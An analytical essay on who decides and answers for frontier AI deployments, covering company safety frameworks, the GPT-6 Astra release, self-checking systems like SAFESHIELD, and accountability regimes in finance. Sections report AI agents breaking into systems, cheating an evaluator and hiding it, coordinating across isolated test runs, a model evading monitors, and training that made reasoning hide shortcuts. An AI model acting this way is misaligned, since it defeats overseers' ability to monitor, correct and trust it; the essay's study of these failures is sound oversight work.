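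The two companies also treat marginal risk differently. Anthropic takes the argument to its board and the Trust, which brings more decision-makers into the process. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly, so the public can object.

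Google DeepMind has relied more on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left approval of its plans for dangerous capabilities to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples. An outsider could not predict from that wording which council would decide about a given model, or which of its members would have to agree.

The table compares the powers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

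| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Internal experts | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who advises | Other staff, and usually outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| What the board can do | Receives the report after approval, but must approve it first if marginal risk plays a major role | Can review and reverse decisions |
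| When outsiders review | If a highly capable model's report is significantly redacted, or if the Trust asks | If OpenAI judges it warranted and a reviewer is available |
| What the company promises to publish | A redacted Risk Report with its reasoning on risks and benefits | Test results and its reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted |
| Is an individual approver named? | No | No |

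### What the public could see of the Astra decision

GPT-6 Astra was the hardest test of OpenAI's procedure so far. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under its framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

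After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, two days before the model came out, confirmed the Critical rating and stated that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

This is some evidence that thresholds set in advance can affect a launch. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in April 2025, well before it had a model that reached that level, and staff who wanted a delay could point to a written rule. But the company had also just had an embarrassing security failure, so it might have slowed down even without the framework.

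The announcements contain plenty of evidence about the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. When testers invited the models to cheat, the predecessor tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses the unfavourable finding that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

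The announcements contain much less about the decision. In them, OpenAI writes "we believe" that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Neither announcement discloses whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended release, whether the chief executive or a delegate accepted the risk, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. They also do not identify who judged the new training controls good enough on 28 August. OpenAI may have all this on file, but readers of the announcements cannot tell who found the reasons for releasing Astra sufficient, even though they can assess many of those reasons themselves.

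### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said the company had shut the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

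OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. The two accounts conflict on whether the team still exists but largely agree on how the company has divided the work.

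On paper, the reorganisation did not change the decision rights. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the team no power to approve or block a release, and neither account suggests that the roles of the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board changed. This supports the claim that procedures outlast the people and teams who work under them.

The quality of the evidence may have changed. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all of it. A model's biological and hacking abilities might each look manageable to a specialist, while someone who saw both would notice that their safeguards depended on the same monitoring software. By OpenAI's account, Jain is the person who should notice such a shared dependency.

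SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the execution of the framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The company's reply to the report did not mention the post, which leaves unclear whether someone still held it or Jain had taken over its duties. OpenAI first named the executive responsible for this work only in answer to a journalist.

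### What the law adds

Company procedures came before the laws, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that does not comply with its own framework. The attorney general is therefore a forum with power over the company, in Bovens's sense, for part of what was previously only a voluntary promise. But the developer still chooses who decides, and it can comply without naming anyone.

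New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. As of early December 2026, New York's version of these duties was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about roles. Companies that sign it agree to define who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives independent assurance that it is adequate. They also agree to describe to the EU's AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives sample wording for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code, with placeholders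 to fill in. The template saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare. But because companies can copy its wording, a well-drafted framework is weak evidence that anyone has thought hard about who should hold which power.

In response to these laws, OpenAI assigns compliance in California to one company in its group, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the Code to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue. But the chief executive or a delegate still makes the deployment decision under the *Preparedness Framework*, and the newer document does not specify whether the Irish board could refuse to release a model in Europe.

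Organisations that only use AI can follow more general standards, which OpenAI also cites as influences. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 calls for documented roles, executive responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for managing AI, and organisations can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. A hospital could use either to make sure that somebody was entitled to refuse NoteAssist. But certification covers the hospital's management system, so it would not show that anyone had properly considered NoteAssist before its launch.

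### "The committee decided"

Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept a committee, function or job title as an answer to who decided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives their position some support. It found that most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

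Defenders of procedures have a good argument for assigning decisions to job titles rather than named people. Only one person is chief executive on any given day, so a title and a date together identify someone. A title also places responsibility where the authority lies, whereas a company that has to supply a name might pick a junior employee who had no power to refuse. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are clearer than many because both assign the final decision to particular positions.

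That reply fails when the office-holder can delegate. OpenAI's chief executive may designate someone else to accept the risk, and an outsider who has only the framework cannot tell whether this happened. The company would have to record the delegation, including when it began and which decisions it covered. Anthropic would similarly need to record whether the Responsible Scaling Officer agreed to a joint decision despite having doubts, because that would be the most informative fact about the approval and two signatures would not show it.

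Committees need a different reply because some decisions are collective. Suppose five members of the hospital's informatics committee vote three to two to approve NoteAssist. If the chair voted against it, a record naming the chair as the person who decided would be false. Minutes that list who attended, how each member voted and why the minority objected would be more accurate than a single name, and the board could question all five members. Thompson's warning against blaming everyone together applies to minutes that say only that "the committee approved the rollout".

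Committees have better reasons to withhold names from the public than to leave them out of the file. Members may speak more freely if they do not expect newspapers to report their doubts, and outsiders could harass people who vote against a popular product. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept these reasons for challengers, whom they would identify only to an outside supervisor. They are poor reasons for hiding the name of a chief executive who accepted the risk, since chief executives are public figures who already sign their companies' accounts.

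Even complete minutes cannot show whether a committee affects decisions. A committee that approves every launch may be advising a careful company, or it may have learned that objecting is pointless. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to publishing how often its reviewers recommended against a release, or how often the people in charge released the model anyway. Both companies could publish those two numbers without naming reviewers or revealing trade secrets.

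## Whether an AI system's own checks can count as governance

A committee can approve an AI system, but it cannot read every answer the system gives afterwards. Some engineers therefore want software inside the system to enforce the rules. They call this self-governance, but critics reply that nothing can govern itself.

### Rules enforced at machine speed

Rahul Chandel argued for self-governing systems on BLOG@CACM, drawing on his experience of running a messaging platform. It delivered two million confirmations, regulatory notices and compliance alerts a second across 47 markets, each with its own rules. If a person spent ten seconds checking each message, the company would need twenty million reviewers working at once. Chandel sees the same mismatch in fraud detection, where software flags a threat in milliseconds but a compliance officer takes days to respond, and in AI systems that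 change their routing decisions every second but are audited once a quarter.

Chandel instead proposes "autonomic governance", in which the system would apply policies without waiting for a person, adjust its enforcement as risks change, and correct violations before the harm spreads. Chandel bases the idea on Kubernetes, a widely used program that restarts failed services without an engineer's help. Examples include code that blocks an algorithm's deployment unless it passes checks for the local rules, and trading software that suspends a currency pair when it detects manipulation. Chandel reports that such systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual review, but gives no figures for the comparison.

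The speed argument is convincing for individual messages but much weaker for Chandel's other complaint, that every new algorithm set off weeks of legal and compliance review. Releasing an algorithm is a deployment decision. These decisions are far less frequent than messages, so people can review them, even if they do it too slowly. A company could fix the delay by hiring more reviewers or involving them earlier.

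### What SAFESHIELD records

*SAFESHIELD*, the safety framework for small language models, shows what enforcement at this speed can look like. It divides the handling of each request into four decisions:

1. Admission: may this request enter the system?
2. Routing: which instructions apply to a request of this kind?
3. Evidence: has the system found documents good enough to base an answer on?
4. Release: may the user see the answer?

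The software records every pass or block in a *decision trace*. Each entry gives the rule, the evidence, the outcome, the stage that made the decision, and context such as the time and a request number. In one sample record, the software blocks a request at admission because the request matches a rule against overriding the system's instructions. In another, it clears a question about the capital of France in 917 milliseconds.

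In a test of 400 harmful requests from a public benchmark, the checks cut the share of unsafe answers from 15.75% for the unprotected model to 0.25%, or one request, for the full system. The system also correctly handled 498 of a more varied set of 600 scenarios meant to resemble real use. It did worst, at 70% correct, on scenarios that tested whether an answer was acceptable, since these often required a value judgement, as when a user asked for comparisons between protected groups.

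In another experiment, the admission check ran and recorded its rejections but could not stop anything. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A trace can therefore contain many rejections that blocked nothing, so a reviewer needs to know whether a recorded "reject" had any effect.

The trace's "responsibility" field holds the name of a stage, such as release. No field identifies the person who set the threshold or approved the system. The paper states that traces do not establish accountability by themselves, and that nobody has yet tested how usable they are for human auditors.

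### The referee and the self-driving car

Sawaf would not call any of this governance, however well it worked. He defines governing as exercising authority, oversight and accountability over something, and says that whoever governs must be distinct from whatever they govern. He calls an arrangement "reflexive" when a party governs itself. His criticism extends beyond filters inside a model to the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company sets its own danger thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether to release the model.

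Sawaf argues that self-governance is not governance, because refereeing, licensing and auditing depend on who does them. If a football team calls its own fouls, the match has no referee, even if every call is correct. Drivers who print their own licences are likewise unlicensed, even if they drive well. Sawaf considers the objection that a self-driving car still drives and a selfie is still a photograph. He replies that a car, unlike a referee, has done its job if the passengers arrive, whoever or whatever steers.

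Sawaf argues that professions said to regulate themselves are not a counterexample, because the label is misleading. Institutions that call themselves self-governing, he says, give authority to people outside the governed body and work under external oversight. He adds that banks, drug companies and listed firms all came under outside judges, in some cases after expensive failures.

The Qualified Person who certifies medicines works for the manufacturer but can still refuse a batch, because the law defines the job, inspectors read the register, and the state can suspend whoever signed. This precedent supports letting someone inside the company judge with outside backing, rather than requiring every judgement to be made outside the company.

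### A judgment layer outside the system

Sawaf proposes putting a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. Each request would pass through the layer before reaching the system, and each answer or action would pass through it before taking effect. The layer would make a narrow set of decisions under rules written by governments. The company operating the AI system could not build, host or maintain the layer, and someone other than that company would oversee it. Outsiders could inspect its decisions.

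Sawaf accepts Chandel's point about speed. Courts and auditors can work after the fact because the people they judge act at human speed, but an outside layer that judges an AI system would have to keep up with it, and so would also be software. Both agree that machines must do the routine enforcement but disagree about who should control them.

The proposal has some gaps:

- Sawaf objects that existing regulation depends on companies' cooperation, but a company would also have to send its traffic through the layer. A law could require that, and inspectors would then have to look for traffic that went around it.
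- He holds that serious oversight must reach a model's internal reasoning, yet the layer he describes sits in the channel between system and user. He leaves the technical design to a later paper.
- The layer would itself make mistakes, and someone would have to answer for them. Sawaf leaves open which bodies should run it and where their authority would come from.
- He excludes models that run locally or in isolated environments. *SAFESHIELD* is designed for small models of this kind, so the layer would not replace its checks.

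Sawaf treats testing as a separate task, so nobody yet knows how often such a layer would be wrong or how much it would slow a system down.

### How much depends on the word

Part of Sawaf's argument depends on the meaning of "governance" and is easy to avoid. A hospital could relabel NoteAssist's internal checks "automated compliance", and his objection to the word would no longer apply, though nothing would have changed for patients. His argument also conflicts with ordinary usage, since people can call a country self-governing without contradiction because its citizens divide the work of ruling, judging and voting among themselves.

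His argument about reliability is better. If a system judges its own outputs, whatever corrupts the outputs may corrupt the judgement too. He allows two exceptions: when the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, like a thermostat measuring a room's temperature, and when its failures are independent of the system's. He thinks neither applies to an AI system that judges its own behaviour against its own principles.

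The results in *SAFESHIELD* suggest that whether an AI system's own checks can count as governance is a matter of degree. One of its checks asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time will pass. On a deliberately confusing set of questions, the check scored 0.723, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one false answer and one correct answer, it would rate the false one as more suspect about 72% of the time.

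Another check uses the same small model to compare its answer with documents the system has retrieved. In a test of 200 examples, 96.0% of the release decisions were correct. When the researchers withheld the documents from the release check, accuracy fell to 69.5%, largely because the system blocked many more answers. A model can apparently check its own answers quite well when it can compare them with an outside source. However, the test used short factual questions and gave the model no incentive to hide anything.

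Sawaf's last argument applies even to a system that catches every harmful answer it produces. He says such a system would still lack legitimacy, meaning that others could not independently verify its claims about itself. This seems right but incomplete. Even if an outside laboratory tested the system and confirmed that its check was flawless, the hospital would still not know who had allowed NoteAssist onto the wards. However accurate the check is, it has no authority to approve a deployment and cannot be held accountable for one.

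### When systems misreport what they did

A self-check is least useful when the system can alter the result. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examines the agents that broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its paper *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents also "cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it". They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and no human directed their individual steps.

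The scale made the problem harder to see. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) counted 1,200 agents, which handed their work to two later generations that went undetected for weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI wiped the message board the agents were using, and that the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, OpenAI engaged two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, but METR said its review would be brief and would answer specific questions rather than trace every root cause.

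The UN's AI panel and its critics disagree about the lesson, but less than the critics suggest. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of turning a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery that needs computational fixes. But in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel named overlooked basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. On either view, OpenAI needed people and controls that did not rely on the agents' own account.

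A model's reports can also become less informative without anyone breaking into the system. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened when training put pressure on that reasoning. During a small training run, language about shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

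Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The run with pressure was not part of any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore still worthwhile, but a clean result means less if training has rewarded the model for producing one.

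### A second model from the same company

A company might answer Sawaf by having a different model do the checking, which could make the checker's errors less like those of the model that wrote the drafts. Suppose NoteAssist writes 10,000 drafts at the hospital in a month, and 100 of them omit a follow-up. A second model reads every draft and misses one in ten of the bad ones. If its misses don't depend on the kind of omission, about 10 bad drafts reach a clinician.

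Now suppose that the vendor trained both models on notes that rarely mentioned abnormal scans, and that 60 of the 100 omissions concern scans. If the checker misses all 60 as well as a tenth of the other 40, 64 bad drafts get through. The checker then adds very little protection against the most common omission. A checker from another vendor might do better, but only if its training data and methods differ in ways that matter for scans. The hospital can find out by testing both models on the same set of known omissions and counting how many they both miss.

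A company can control a checker even if the checker's errors are independent of the model's. *SAFESHIELD* screens incoming requests with a classifier from Meta and writes its answers with a different model, Qwen, so the two may well have different weaknesses. But whoever deploys the system controls the rules and thresholds for both, and could relax them the day before a launch. Conversely, a regulator that checked NoteAssist with a copy of the vendor's model would be independent of the vendor, but its checker would share all of the model's blind spots.

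A second model from the same company can catch some errors, and how much it helps can be measured, but it is not independent enough to settle a dispute about whether the company took too much risk. Companies can find their own failures when they look for them. Anthropic already had about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations, but scanned them for incidents only when prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the scan found three incidents, later four, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

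### Rules written by people, enforced by software

A reader of Chandel's post objected that the proposal would be like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and AI would execute them. It was mainly for routine compliance work, such as monitoring transactions, and in any high-stakes case the system should stop and refer the matter to a person.

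This division of labour works well when the rule is exact, but less well when applying it takes judgement. Software can switch a pilot off on the day its approval expires, probably more consistently than a busy manager would. But a rule such as "Block answers that are unfair to a protected group" leaves the software to decide what is unfair, and *SAFESHIELD* found that kind of decision to be among the hardest.

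Referring hard cases to a person works only if the system can identify which cases are hard. If NoteAssist does not detect an abnormality in a scan, it may not refer the scan to a doctor, so the cases that most need human review may never receive it. A hospital can compensate by also sending doctors a random sample of the cases that the system classified as easy.

Chandel's original post went further than the reply. It described systems that interpret "evolving policies without human mediation" and adjust their own governance strategies. A fraud filter that raises its threshold from $500 to $5,000 because customers are complaining changes how much risk the bank takes. If the bank's risk officer had allowed the filter to move the threshold between $400 and $600, changes within that range would follow a human rule. Without such limits, the filter has in effect made a deployment decision that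 nobody with authority approved.

### One passed check at the hospital

Suppose the chief medical officer approved version 2.1 of NoteAssist for adult primary care until 30 June. The system includes a release check that compares each draft with the patient's test results and blocks any draft that leaves out a follow-up. On 8 July, NoteAssist drafts a summary for a nine-year-old on the children's ward, and the draft passes the check.

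A trace in the style of *SAFESHIELD* might record the stage (release), the rule (every abnormal result needs a follow-up), the evidence (one abnormal scan, matched to a sentence in the draft), the outcome (release) and the time (10:42 on 8 July). Every entry could be accurate, and the hospital would still have used NoteAssist on a patient it was not approved for, eight days after the approval expired.

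| Question | What the pass establishes | Where the rest of the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft mention a follow-up for the scan? | Probably, depending on the check's error rate | Clinicians who reread a sample of passed drafts |
| Is it the right follow-up? | Nothing, because the check looks only for a mention | The clinician responsible for the patient |
| Was NoteAssist approved for this patient on this date? | Nothing | The scope of the approval, which shows that it was not |
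| Who decided how many omissions were acceptable? | Nothing | The written standard and the name of whoever set it |
| Who accepted the remaining risk, and did anyone object? | Nothing | The decision record for the rollout |
| Who can withdraw NoteAssist from the ward? | Nothing | The hospital's procedures |

The hospital could automate part of the third answer. If the release check had included the patient group and the expiry date, the software would have blocked the draft. The check would be enforcing the officer's decision, and the hospital would need to control who could edit the date. An administrator who changed "30 June" to "31 December" would extend the approval without authority, and every later pass would look correct.

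### Using self-checks as evidence

An approver who understands these limits can still learn a lot from a self-check, including how often it allows harmful requests and blocks harmless ones. When *SAFESHIELD*'s checks screened 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, they blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones. Harmful requests are usually rare, however. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a system with the same error rates would block 88 of them and let 12 through. It would also block about 1,040 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its blocks would be justified. An approver should expect staff who see that many false alarms to start ignoring the check or switching it off.

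Results should also be broken down by type of case. *SAFESHIELD*'s overall accuracy of 83% on the 600 scenarios combines 97% on questions likely to produce invented facts with 70% on the acceptability of answers. An approver worried mainly about unacceptable answers should use the 70% figure.

Clinicians need to check passed drafts as well as blocked ones, because the dangerous errors are among the passes. If they reread 300 randomly chosen passed drafts and find no missed follow-up, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of missed follow-ups among passed drafts is below 1%. They should check the drafts against the laboratory's own test results, which NoteAssist cannot edit. For the same reason, agents' activity logs should be kept where the agents cannot freely write to them, ideally in a tamper-evident form.

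An approver should also ask the vendor whether training rewarded the model for passing this check. If so, Google's finding suggests that fewer alarms could mean either that the model behaves better or that it reveals less of what it does. A second test that the vendor did not use in training can help distinguish the two. Somebody should also submit a few drafts with known omissions to the live system, to confirm that a recorded block keeps a draft from reaching a clinician.

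These results are more useful if the approval states in advance what would end it. The chief medical officer could write that NoteAssist must be withdrawn if a monthly sample of 300 drafts with abnormal results contains more than six missed follow-ups, because six is the 2% the hospital had agreed to tolerate. Software can draw the sample and send out the count, but the approval still has to name the person who receives the count and has the power to switch NoteAssist off.

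## Does naming an approver change what people do?

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect people to decide more carefully when their names are on the decision. A sceptic could reply that the name only determines who gets blamed if something goes wrong.

No published study appears to compare AI deployments before and after a rule requiring a named approver. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments and from banks and listed companies that have worked under similar rules for years.

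### When expecting questions improves judgement

In 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave students the evidence in a murder case and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. The students gave too much weight to whatever they read first, as people often do, unless they were told before reading that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them after they had read the evidence made no difference.

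Expecting to be questioned seems to have changed how students took in the evidence, but it did not correct opinions they had already formed. A hospital should therefore name the approver of NoteAssist before testing starts rather than in the week of the launch.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking if people know about it before they form an opinion and if the audience they must answer to:

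- has views they do not know
- wants an accurate answer
- cares about how they decided more than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Approvers of AI systems often work in worse conditions. If the chief executive has already announced a launch date, the approver knows what the audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

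Accountability can also make people use irrelevant evidence. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mix of useful and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts influenced accountable people more than unaccountable people, perhaps because accountable people were trying to consider everything. An approver with a 300-page file could make the same mistake. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

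### Judging the decision or the result

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge approvers on how they decided rather than on the outcome. A 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw supports this. Students chose which of a brewery's products should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had sold badly, and then divided a further sum between the products. Those who expected to be assessed on how they decided put less of the new money into the failing product than those who expected to be assessed on their results. A manager whose AI pilot is going badly faces a similar temptation to extend it.

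The benefit of holding people accountable for their process depends on the task. In three studies published in 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues asked people to make predictions from several clues. People held accountable for their process did better than those held accountable for their results when each clue added separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Deployment decisions often look like the second, harder kind of task. For example, a 2% omission rate may be tolerable if clinicians reread every draft but dangerous if they do not.

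A ten-month forecasting tournament produced the opposite result. The organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

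Tournament forecasters see many results and can learn from them. A hospital's approver might decide on only four systems a year, and harm from a bad decision might take months to appear, so judging the approver by outcomes would mostly reward luck. It makes more sense to judge the original approval on its reasoning and the approver's later supervision partly on frequent results, such as a monthly count of missed follow-ups.

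None of these participants had a career at stake, and few experiments last long enough for people to learn how to use paperwork to satisfy those they answer to.

### Senior managers in British finance

British bankers have careers at stake. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

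The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities and the firm keeps a map of its management structure. One senior manager role covers internal operations and technology, so a bank that installs an AI system in those areas should already have someone who answers for it. At the time of the evaluation, a regulator had to approve every senior manager in advance. Firms also had to certify each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm were fit for their jobs.

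Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business and to supervise work they delegate. The regulator can penalise them for a failure there only if it proves that they did not take those steps. Parliament had legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but abandoned the idea in 2016. Like the EU's Qualified Persons, senior managers are judged more on how they did the job than on the outcome.

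In the evaluation's survey, 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the firms that replied reported positive and meaningful changes in the industry's behaviour. About 70% of the regulator's supervisors found that the regime helped them hold individuals to account. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of the financial institutions covered. A more serious problem is that the respondents were answering their own regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which itself advises some caution for this reason.

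A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body, is more useful because it asked bank employees, who had less reason to praise the regime. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the mix of people surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group outside the regime.

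Firms also described specific changes, such as better handovers between senior staff. UK Finance's *SMCR*, an account of a survey by the banks' trade body, quotes critics who complained that the regime had encouraged a focus on recording decisions instead of on culture. Both could be right, since a written handover helps a new owner of an AI system, but a manager can also write one mainly for self-protection.

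There is less evidence that the regime led to penalties. In about four and a half years, firms sent the Prudential Regulation Authority 16 notices of disciplinary action against senior managers, compared with about 7,850 senior manager roles. Firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but earlier pay rules already required such cuts, and the data did not show that the regime made them more common.

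The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, has also taken formal action against few senior managers. In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that since the start of 2022 it had closed 28 investigations of senior managers with no formal action and two with a fine or public censure. Another 23 were still open. These figures could mean most managers had taken reasonable steps, or that regulators struggle to prove they had not.

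One of the few successful cases resembles an AI deployment. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure TSB properly supervised the supplier running the platform. Because supervising that supplier was part of his job, he could not defend himself by saying that many people had worked on the launch. But the fine came five years after the migration, so it could only influence other executives.

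### Fewer certificates, the same senior managers

The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents to a 2025 consultation said the certificate had become a formality. Some firms were carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year. The government plans to remove certification from statute and let regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them first. It would also repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities, leaving regulators to write their own.

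In October 2026, the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports an estimated 53% cut in firms' annual compliance costs, along with the FCA's warning that regulators might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. The changes could take effect in the second half of 2027, but they depend on a bill that was still in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

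Senior managers would keep their duty to take reasonable steps, so the reform distinguishes a yearly signature on a long list of staff, which many firms regard as paperwork, from personal responsibility for a defined part of the business. Firms had an interest in calling the paperwork useless, but their complaint is still a warning to any organisation that plans to collect hundreds of AI approvals a year.

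### Executives who sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

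In the summer of 2002, the US markets regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, which let researchers study the effect of a signature almost by itself. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found no meaningful market reaction, whether or not a company certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied only banks and found that their share prices rose when executives certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to assess. A signature may therefore reassure people who have little other information. But share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors may have been wrong about whether signing changed how executives behaved.

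Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou (2006) found that companies' financial reporting became more cautious after certification began. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Some of the manipulation apparently moved to places where a signature on the accounts mattered less, much as some US agencies relabelled AI uses around the April 2026 deadline. The Act also tightened auditing and internal controls, so neither result can be attributed to the signature alone.

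Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with a huge accounting fraud, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said subordinates had hidden the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. When a certificate covers only what the signer knows, the signer can benefit from not asking questions. An AI approval would be stronger if it listed the reports the approver had read and the questions they had asked.

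### When the name absorbs the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the automation that had confused them.

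In a more recent example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but had not designed the software or decided that one person was enough to supervise it.

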